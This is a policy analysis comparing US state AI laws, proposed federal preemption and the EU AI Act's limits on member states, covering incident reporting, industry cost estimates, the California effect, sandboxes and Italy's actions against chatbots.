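Rules conflict when no single procedure satisfies all of them. Suppose one state required chatbot companies to keep any conversation in which a user mentioned suicide, so that investigators could read it, and another required them to delete such conversations within a day. A company would have to sort its users by location or leave one of the states. Conflicts would be most dangerous in an emergency. California officials now recommend giving the state the power to order a model's shutdown. If it gained that power, it might order a shutdown while another state ordered the developer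 to keep the model running because local hospitals depended on it.

Business groups often treat the number of different state rules and the strictness of those rules as one problem. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) warns of the cost of "50 bespoke compliance programs". CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, say that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". The two complaints cannot both be true of the same rule. A company that follows the strictest version everywhere has one compliance program, so its real objection is to how strict that version is and who wrote it.

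### One incident, three reports

Suppose a developer discovers at noon on a Monday that one of its models has caused an incident covered by all three frontier AI laws. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, and it can report to California at the same time, so the different deadlines add almost no work. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets a developer amend its report later, so it does not have to finish investigating before it reports.

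Other differences cost more. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the three laws.

| Requirement | California | New York | Illinois | What the difference costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Almost nothing, if the company reports everywhere within 72 hours |
| Definition of an incident | Its own wording | Its own wording | Its own wording | A legal check for each state |
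| Filings on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes | Two sets of records to keep current |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | One audit, which only Illinois requires |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | Possibly three penalties for one mistake |

A single reporting process would save little now because only three states have their own reporting laws. As an invented example, suppose that investigating an incident and writing it up takes 100 hours, and that each filing, including checking the legal definition, takes another 10. Reporting to three states would take 130 hours and reporting to one federal office 110, a saving of 15 percent. At $500 an hour, the 20 hours saved would be worth $10,000 per incident, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If all fifty states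 had such laws, reporting would take 600 hours, and a single process would save 82 percent of that time.

The attention a single rule saves may also matter more than the money. In the first three days after a model escapes, the engineers who have to contain it are also the people who can answer officials' questions, and answering one set of questions instead of three leaves them more time for containment.

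Some differences would remain even with a single process. Under the June 2026 House draft, both federal and state attorneys general could have gone to court to enforce the same definition. And California's law already provides a way to avoid a separate state filing. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer may then comply with that rule instead of reporting to California. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates state law. Congress could therefore spare companies the California filing without preempting anything, if its rule were strong enough for Cal OES to designate.

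### The trillion-dollar estimate

The largest cost figure in the dispute comes from privacy law. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. They wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose current donors include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft (ITIF, *Our Supporters*).

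Castro and colleagues counted the privacy restrictions each state had passed since 2003. They then added a fraction of every other state's restrictions to each state's total, using a larger fraction for states with bigger markets. They multiplied the result by a measure of each industry's software spending per worker, assuming that restrictions hurt data-heavy industries more. Then they compared this index with business earnings, roughly what companies have left after paying suppliers and workers. A one-point rise in the index was associated with 0.39 percent lower earnings.

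They treated California's 2018 privacy law as ten restrictions, which implied a loss of 3.9 percent of the state's $1.19 trillion in business earnings, or $46 billion a year. They also assumed that all fifty states would pass privacy laws over 15 years, at the same pace as breach-notification laws, and that most of these laws would be weak. Out-of-state costs would then be about $98 billion a year for the first five years and $107 billion a year for the next five, or slightly more than $1 trillion over ten years.

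The main problem is that the index counts restrictions without measuring how much they differ between states. The model would estimate the same cost for fifty identical state laws as for fifty contradictory ones with the same number of restrictions. The model therefore cannot show what companies would save if the rules were uniform. The comparison with earnings adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states, so some of the lower earnings may have nothing to do with privacy law.

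The headline of ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), refers to the extra cost compared with a single federal law, but the study by Castro and colleagues did not model a federal law. A Texas company with customers in California would have to obey a federal privacy law too. ITIF's *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) had estimated that a strict one would cost about $122 billion a year. The fifty state laws would eventually cost $239 billion a year, counting costs both inside and outside each state. Over ten years, the difference of $117 billion a year would come close to the headline figure, but the two estimates use different methods. When ITIF applied both kinds of method to the state laws in force in 2021, the results differed by $15 billion.

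*The State of Privacy* (Johnson 2026), also from ITIF, found more significant areas of agreement than of disagreement among state privacy laws. That suggests companies can reuse much of their work from one state to the next.

If uniformity were worth $100 billion a year, companies should have been willing to accept a fairly strict federal law to get it. Alvarez (2025) argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the companies now complaining of a patchwork were often the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have preempted state laws. Alvarez wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes a moratorium. The companies may have expected those bills to cost them more than the patchwork did, which would mean they cared more about how strict the rules were than about how many there were.

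### Estimates for AI

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $39 billion comes from assuming that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20 percent among firms that provide professional services to the government. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. To calculate it, CCIA took a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and credited the entire increase to preemption. That is right only if AI would add nothing to the economy without preemption. If state laws would have held back a tenth of the growth, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

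The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, predicted that Colorado's 2024 AI act would leave the state with roughly 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. It assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries. The institute's separate estimates for AI developers also depended heavily on its assumptions. It estimated 328 fewer jobs in 2030 if the act cut venture capital deals by 17 percent, the smallest fall that one study found after Europe's data protection law, and 30,359 fewer if the act cut the technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40 percent. Nobody can check these predictions against results, because the legislature replaced the act before it took effect.

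Crenshaw and Richards extended the Colorado model to the whole country and reported losses of 92,000 to 713,000 jobs. They write that the institute "projects" a 1 percent fall in productivity, but the institute had assumed a 1 percent cost increase in its model. Their result also doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork, because if every state had Colorado's act, the country would have one rule. A federal law with the same duties would presumably cost about as much. The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure also measures the cost of regulation, not the cost of having several regulators.

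None of these estimates isolates what companies would pay because state AI rules differ. AEI calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take.

### How many state AI laws there are

Advocates of preemption often count bills instead of laws. David Sacks cited 1,200 bills introduced in a single year. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* cites the legislative tracker MultiState, which found that states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025. Only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies.

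Other counts for 2025 are similar. CCIA found 131 laws in data that ran only to July. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a Stanford count of 150, and Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives New York University's count of 159. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports Public Citizen's calculation that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws, including rules for self-driving vehicles.

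Many of these laws impose little or no cost on a national business. In 2024, for example, 22 states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 16 set up bodies to study AI's effects on government and society. The pace has also slowed slightly. Brennen counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

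Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most of the laws build on earlier ones in California and New York, which require warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm. A company can easily show everyone the strictest warning. But the laws differ on age checks and parental oversight, and *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, points out that Georgia's law also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms. If a company applied the strictest age check nationwide, it would collect proof of age from adults in states that do not require it. That could drive away users and might conflict with a privacy law like Maryland's, which limits the data companies may collect.

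### Start-ups and large companies

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Crenshaw and Richards say that recent California rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. That would be 3.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500,000, and almost nothing for one that takes in $500 million. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that founders waste engineering talent on contradictory rules while their Chinese rivals follow a single national framework.

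The Chamber's survey found that 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third would use AI less if they faced rules like California's and Colorado's. These are predictions by people who would like lighter rules, many of whom would be exempt. Crenshaw and Richards give the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to expand across state lines, but California's privacy law covers few coffee shops. Castro and colleagues explain that it applies only to businesses that have more than about $25 million in revenue, handle large numbers of people's data, or earn most of their revenue by selling such data. The App Association, quoted by S&P Global, concedes that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

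The concern is more reasonable for a start-up that sells hiring or lending software in twenty states, since it may fall under many different laws on how businesses use AI. But the House bills would mostly leave those laws alone. Alvarez accepts that small firms may have some reason to worry, but argues that the largest companies would gain at least as much from preemption.

### When one state's rule governs the country

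Companies sometimes follow one state's strict rule everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product. Political scientists call this the California effect. Suppose a safety check costs 50 cents per user, and a company has 100 million users outside the states that require it. Extending the check to them would cost $50 million. The company would do so if maintaining a second version of the product cost $80 million, but would limit the check to the strict states if a second version cost $10 million.

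Illinois's law on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, did not bring the same protections to people in other states. The law requires written consent and lets people sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. But companies could cheaply switch off a feature in one state, so people in Illinois lost some products. Castro and colleagues report that Nest left facial recognition out of its home devices for Illinois customers, and that Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, pulled out of the state.

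AI companies can vary a warning or a feature by state, but training a second frontier model is expensive, so a state rule on training would probably in practice apply nationwide. Reporting rules fall in between. Anyone in Ohio can read for free a safety framework published to comply with a California rule, but the framework does not change what Ohio customers can buy.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether a state may have this much influence. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, nearly all of it from other states. Because cuts from one pig are sold in many markets, farmers elsewhere could not easily apply California's standard only to the pork they sold there. The producers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice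 control business beyond its borders. The Court rejected any general rule against state laws with such effects. It also upheld, by five votes to four, the dismissal of the producers' separate claim that the law burdened interstate trade too heavily, but no single rationale had majority support.

The ruling in *Ross* weakens the interstate-commerce argument in the Department of Justice memo, because the government now needs more than proof that a California law changes what companies do in Texas. But the Constitution lets Congress override a state law that courts have upheld.

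Congress overrode a 2014 Vermont law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Vermont is a tiny market, yet some large food companies, including General Mills, decided to label their products nationwide instead of printing separate packages. The law took effect in July 2016, and within a month President Obama had signed the weaker federal standard that replaced it.

No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry feared the substance of Vermont's rule and its likely spread more than the burden of complying with one state's unusual rule. Critics of the rule also had a strong argument on the merits, since experts broadly agreed that the food carried no additional risk and many thought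 prominent labels would confuse shoppers. The episode weakens the case for preempting AI laws in advance. If a state passes a bad AI law that threatens to spread, Congress can respond within weeks of its taking effect, provided enough members agree it is bad.

### What a central regulator can do better

A single regulator can hire experts that most states could not afford on their own. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists to evaluate drugs and medical devices. Few states could recruit even a small team able to test a frontier model.

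The federal government can also use secret information to evaluate models. To judge whether a model's answers would really help somebody build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know facts about weapon design that very few state officials are allowed to see. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The federal government can therefore apply this knowledge without displacing state law.

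Pooled reports make patterns easier to see. Suppose ten developers share a hidden weakness, and each has a 10 percent chance of an incident in a given year. An office that receives every report has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least two incidents, enough to suggest a common cause. If two offices each receive reports from only five developers and don't share them, the chance that at least one office sees two or more incidents falls to 16 percent. That is a good reason to send every report to one office, but states can do this while keeping their own reporting laws. California's statute already allows officials to pass reports to the federal government. Common definitions would help, because officials can't meaningfully combine incident counts if each state defines an incident differently.

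A national rule also stops companies from avoiding regulation by moving to a more lenient state. This matters little for products sold everywhere, since a state can usually regulate what companies sell to its residents. It matters more for models that a developer trains and tests internally, because a state may struggle to regulate a model that nobody there builds or uses. A federal minimum that states could exceed would be enough to solve this problem.

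### One mistake everywhere

A single rule exposes everyone to its mistakes. Suppose any government that writes an AI rule has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious harm. If Congress writes the only rule, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody is protected. If three states write rules independently and companies follow the strictest everywhere, people are left unprotected only if all three states miss the harm, which has a less than 1 percent chance of happening.

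The same arithmetic also gives a reason to prefer a single rule. Suppose each government also has a 20 percent chance of banning something useful by mistake. With one national rule, the chance that the country loses it is 20 percent. With three states whose strictest rule governs everyone, the chance rises to 49 percent, because only one of them has to make the mistake. Several rules therefore protect people better against missed harms but expose them to more overreach. People who fear a catastrophe more than the loss of a useful product should prefer several rules, at least where the California effect is strong. Neither calculation holds if states copy one another, since three states with the same definition of an incident will miss the same incidents.

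A single regulator may also have a conflict of interest. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress eventually created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961, a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966 and growing concern about safety. The FRONTIER Act would give its main powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department exists largely to promote American business.

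Neglect can do as much damage as capture, as it did in the EPA's regulation of industrial chemicals before 2016. Federal AI policy has the opposite problem of changing quickly. The administration spent 2025 trying to remove state rules in the name of light regulation, and Brennen notes that by mid-2026 it had restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national security grounds. If a single federal office held all the authority, a change of mind in the White House could tighten or loosen protection for the whole country at once.

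States are also open to pressure. Their offices are small, and fewer reporters and watchdog groups follow them. A company that wants weaker rules has to persuade many legislatures instead of one agency, but lobbying California's legislature can also shape New York's law when New York rewrites it to match California's.

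## How the European Union limits its member states

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed central rules, which the 2025 American moratorium did not. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that decides who gets a loan. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and it places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The 27 member states enforce much of the Act but are allowed to add little to it.

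### What a member state may not add

The EU AI Act is a full harmonisation law, which means member states cannot set stricter or looser rules within its scope. According to *Recital 1* in its preamble, the Act prevents states "from imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorizes them. For example, Spain could not make developers of credit-scoring software hire an outside auditor, because the Act lets them assess their own compliance.

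Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that put their share at 85 percent. It is unclear whether a member state may regulate them. A company could argue that the Act's definition of an AI system covers them, so the Union chose to leave them unregulated. The state could answer that a recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, and that the Union cannot have harmonized a subject on which it set no rule. If the company is right, then for most AI systems the Act works much like the American moratorium.

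### What stays open

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts military, defense and national security uses, along with purely personal ones. It also exempts research and testing before release, except tests in real-world conditions. Member states may pass laws on employers' use of AI that favor workers more than the Act does. Another article lets them restrict police use of remote face recognition more tightly.

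The exception for workers gives member states a good deal of room to make their own rules. A member state could probably make employers audit their hiring software, as New York City does, although a court might have to decide whether job applicants count as workers. The member state would have more trouble making the software's developer change the product.

Italy passed the Union's first comprehensive national AI law in September 2025, and kept it within these limits. The law expressly adds no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. It mostly regulates the people and institutions that use AI. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, lawyers and other professionals must tell their clients, and judges must decide cases themselves. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Anyone who harms a person by spreading a deepfake of them without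 their consent can go to prison for one to five years, whereas Minnesota's nudification ban penalizes the company that offers the tool.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as lending and hiring will apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

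Since December 2, 2026, the amendments have also barred companies from offering AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

In the earlier worked example, the size of a single rule's drawback depended mostly on how easily the central government could revise it. The Union did well by that measure, since the amendments took effect about eight months after the Commission, its executive body, proposed them. But legislators learned from the delay only that standards and offices were missing. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, so there was no evidence of whether they protect anyone.

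### Programs that test products

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include trials with real users. If the company follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act, but it is still liable for any damage it causes to others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains that the company can use the paperwork from the sandbox to help prove compliance, and that the authority reports on the program every year.

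Every member state was supposed to have an AI regulatory sandbox running by August 2, 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline back a year. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

Spain has made the most progress. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and led to guidelines that December, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a report for the European Parliament's research service. The OECD lists 16 of these guidelines, none of them binding. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany has run a simulation and published its final report in March 2026.

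The usual evidence for sandboxes comes from British finance. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that completed the British program attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the program cut the average time to approval by 40 percent. Promising companies may have been more likely to get in, so the investment figure probably overstates the program's effect. Neither figure measures whether regulators learned which rules work.

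A sandbox tests different products under one rule, so it is not policy experimentation. The 12 companies in Spain's sandbox could show that a documentation requirement is confusing, but not whether a different requirement would have protected people better. Member states also cannot freely vary how they run their sandboxes, because the Commission must set common terms "to avoid fragmentation across the Union". By April 2026 it had published only a draft of those terms. Without common terms, according to Marcelin, companies might choose the least demanding sandbox.

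The Omnibus does allow some variation in another kind of testing. Each state may now decide whether to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft, and may write its own framework for those tests within common minimum conditions. If one country allowed such tests and its neighbor did not, researchers could compare the two.

### Who hears about a serious incident

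The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. This is broader than California's definition because it can include discrimination. But like most of California's categories, it leaves out near misses.

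Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider has 15 days to report, 10 days if someone died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days.

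This system will get little use before December 2027, because the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk do not apply until then. A lender's software that reaches the market before that date and never changes significantly may never come under the reporting duty. The European Commission's guidance on reporting was due on August 2, 2025, but *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared eight weeks later, and only as a draft.

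Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but it is unclear whether the duty required this, since nobody was hurt and the models were still in testing.

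The Omnibus also changed who learns of some incidents. When the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, the company reports incidents to that office, which must inform the country where the company has its EU base. If such a system, made by a developer based in Dublin, injured somebody in Naples, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority, but the amendment does not require it to tell the Italian one.

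### Stopping a system in one country

A national authority can also take a dangerous system off its own market. The European Commission's *Article 79* and the European Commission's *Article 81* set out the steps:

1. An authority that has reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights checks whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
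3. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified.
5. If somebody does object, the Commission rules within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. Every state must then restrict the system, or the first state must lift its restriction.

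One country's warning can therefore lead to protection across the whole Union within months, and that country can keep its own restriction in place during the review. No member state is known to have taken an AI system through the full procedure. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and few requirements apply to high-risk systems until December 2027.

The procedure depends on a breach of the Act, so it helps little with a harm the Act doesn't cover. Article 82 of the EU AI Act (2024) partly fills this gap. If a high-risk system complies but is still dangerous, the authority can make the company remove the danger, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. But the authority must proceed one system at a time and cannot use Article 82 to write a new rule for every lender.

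The Omnibus moved enforcement for the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. The office alone now enforces the Act against most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and against AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still enforce it in some excepted areas, including AI in critical infrastructure and the courts. Otherwise, a national authority that suspects a breach can only send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

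The AI Office has the same advantages over national authorities that a federal regulator has over American states. But if the Office used all four months, a national authority might wait longer for a first answer than Italy took in 2023 to block ChatGPT and let it return.

### The treaty route

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonize national laws. Paragraphs 4 to 6 of that article allow a state to ask for an exception, much as California asks for a waiver.

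Paragraph 4 covers laws a state already had when the Union acted. The state may keep such a law for reasons that include public health, public security and the environment. Paragraph 5 covers new laws and is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the Union adopted its rule. Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to decide, which it can extend by another six in complex cases that pose no danger to health. If it misses the deadline, the state gets its exception.

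Denmark has used paragraph 4 to keep lower limits on nitrites in meat. Nitrites prevent botulism but can form compounds that cause cancer, so Denmark was testing whether meat stays safe with less of them. The Commission refused permission in 1999, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned its refusal on nitrites in 2003, and the Commission has since approved the Danish limits several times. In 2023 the Union lowered its own limits.

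The Commission rarely approves new laws. In 2003 it rejected a plan by the region of Upper Austria to ban genetically modified crops, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2007 that the region had not shown an unusual local problem.

No member state is known to have sought an exception from the AI Act, and it is hard to see how one could succeed. Hardly any state had an AI law to keep when the Act passed. Suppose Dutch doctors found in 2028 that companion chatbots worsen eating disorders among teenagers. Paragraph 5 would not let the Netherlands pass its own rule, because the evidence would concern neither the environment nor the workplace, and teenagers in Belgium would be using the same chatbots. The Netherlands could raise the health problem with the Commission, which would have to consider proposing a remedy. Workplace evidence might qualify, but Article 2 of the Act already lets states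 protect workers.

### Bisphenol A: one fast response and one slow one

EU food-packaging law has a more generous exception, and its history shows how the Union can learn from a member state. A state may temporarily suspend a Union rule on its territory if new information suggests that a permitted material endangers health. In March 2010, Denmark used this power to ban the plastics ingredient bisphenol A, which Minnesota had restricted a year earlier, from food containers for children under three. France followed that summer with a ban on baby bottles containing it.

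The Union banned the bottles in January 2011, ten months after Denmark did. It acted as a precaution, even though the European Food Safety Authority had just found no new evidence that justified changing its estimate of a safe dose. The Danish ban spread quickly, but not because of any measured effect on children.

France then went much further with a 2012 law that banned bisphenol A from all food packaging, starting in 2015. The Union tightened its limits in 2018 but did not adopt a general ban until December 2024, and the ban applied to most products only from July 2026. By then, France's experience had shown that food companies could use other materials. The immediate reason for the Union's ban, however, was a 2023 review in which the food safety authority cut its estimate of a safe daily dose by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk-assessment agency thought the cut was far too large.

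France had a stricter rule than most of its neighbors for more than a decade, and the Union could see that the rule was workable before copying it. The AI Act would make such a long national trial difficult. Like the food-packaging exception, Article 82 lets a state act against something that complies with Union law. But it covers individual AI systems, while Denmark and France could act against every container made with the same substance.

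### Italy's orders against three chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted faster against chatbots than most regulators in Europe. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, which the AI Act leaves intact. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In March it issued a similar order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about a month. In January 2025 it acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

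In response to the ChatGPT order, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force. The task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. No other national authority has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

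Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga explained that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had obeyed the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so pending cases about continuing conduct should pass to Ireland.

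The other two orders have lasted longer. The Garante fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, and no court is known to have overturned the fine. The Garante's restriction on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. Neither case produced a rule for the whole Union. A foreign company with no EU base has no lead authority, so each country can act against it independently. National authorities therefore have the most freedom to act when a company has just arrived in Europe, which is also when a warning is most useful.

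When cases are handed to a lead authority, it can still catch problems early. In 2024 Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause training AI on Europeans' public posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with better notices and an easier way to object. The regulator also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train its chatbot Grok. But if every case goes to one authority, no other authority can step in when that one is slow.

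All these authorities were enforcing the same law, so comparing their responses can show how quickly regulators act but not which rule works best. Italy's block briefly created a comparison group. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output roughly halved in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for ways around the block increased. This is useful evidence of a ban's drawbacks, and the economists could collect it only because other countries had not imposed one.

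### How much learning the Union keeps

The channels in the AI Act preserve early warning much better than policy experimentation, and most of them have barely started.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Known use under the AI Act | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Whether companies can follow the common rule | One operating in May 2026 | Deadline moved from August 2026 to August 2027 |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems | Harms as they arise | None due yet | Little to report on until December 2027 |
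| Incident reports on general-purpose models | Harms from the most capable models | OpenAI notified EU authorities in 2026 | Enforceable only since August 2026 |
| Provisional national restrictions | A dangerous system in one country | None known | Few high-risk requirements to enforce until December 2027 |
| Treaty exceptions | How a different national rule works | None known | Six months for a decision, or up to twelve |

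Only the last channel lets a state try a different rule, and AI laws will seldom qualify for it. States can experiment mainly where the AI Act leaves them room, as with employers' use of AI, police face recognition and road tests. That room does not extend to safety rules for general-purpose models. States also find it difficult to regulate consumer chatbots except through other laws, such as the GDPR.

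Even so, the Union gives up less than the American moratorium would have. Under the moratorium, a state that discovered a new harm could have enforced the general laws that survived or asked Congress to act. Under the AI Act, a national authority can often restrict the AI system, and the Commission must respond by a deadline if another state objects. Where the AI Office has sole control, the authority can at least demand a reply within four months.

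That advantage depends on the central rule being in force. Until December 2027, a bank in the Union can use AI to turn down a borrower without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The GDPR gives the borrower some protection against fully automated decisions. But a member state that wanted its own interim standards for credit-scoring software would have to argue that the Act does not yet bar them.

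## Designs that keep some of both

Congress has options between a permanent ceiling and fifty separate sets of AI rules. It can set a minimum, let a ceiling expire, exempt a state or divide the subject with the states. The fourth premise, that no available design gives both learning and uniformity, is therefore too strong. But no design keeps all of both, and some apparent compromises keep very little.

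### A floor that large states exceed

A federal floor preserves almost all early warning, because any state can still require reports, investigate and sue. It also preserves most policy experimentation, but states can only try rules stricter than the federal ones. A state could test a stricter audit but not a lighter one, so if the federal minimum were useless, no state could show that by doing without it.

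Companies gain less, because they would know the minimum that applies in every state but not how much more each state might require. If California adopted the cap on recursive self-improvement that its officials recommended in November, developers that could not afford to train a separate model for the state would in effect follow its rule everywhere. California, rather than Congress, would then have set something close to a single national rule on training.

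A federal floor is also harder to pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears the spread of state rules more than any single federal rule. A floor lets states keep adding rules, so companies have little reason to accept it.

### A ceiling that expires

Suppose the national rule in the earlier worked example binds everyone for three years, after which four states may test their own. The rule averages 3 a year while it lasts, or 9 in all. There is an even chance that it was good, in which case everyone keeps it for the remaining seven years and collects 70. Otherwise the states start testing replacements, which is worth 62.5 with seven years left:

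9 + ½ × 70 + ½ × 62.5 = 75.3

Four states that could start testing at once would earn 92.5. If Congress made the ceiling permanent regardless of what the rule had achieved, the total would fall to 30. With an even chance of that, the sunset design's expected value falls to about 53.

Congress has renewed such bars before. It extended the Internet Tax Freedom Act's three-year moratorium several times before making it permanent in 2016, and in 2003 it made the expiring credit-reporting preemption permanent. A freeze also prevents the trials that would help Congress decide whether to renew it. The June 2026 House draft gave legislators another reason to renew, because its audit requirement would have expired along with the bar on state laws. Opponents of preemption could not have let the bar expire without losing the audits too, unless Congress renewed the audit requirement separately.

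AI can change a lot in three years, even though that is a short time for Congress. A three-year freeze on state AI development laws starting in December 2023 would have lasted until December 2026 and blocked the California, New York and Illinois laws from which the House sponsors took much of their bill. Federal policy reversed twice in that time. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was openly calling for licenses for powerful models in 2023, but by 2025 the administration was fighting state rules. Then in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model, Fable.

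Even careful forecasts of what governments will accept became outdated quickly. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded from evidence through June 2026 that shutdown powers had lost support, because none of the newer state bills it examined contained them. The FRONTIER Act proposed such a power in July, and by November California officials wanted one too.

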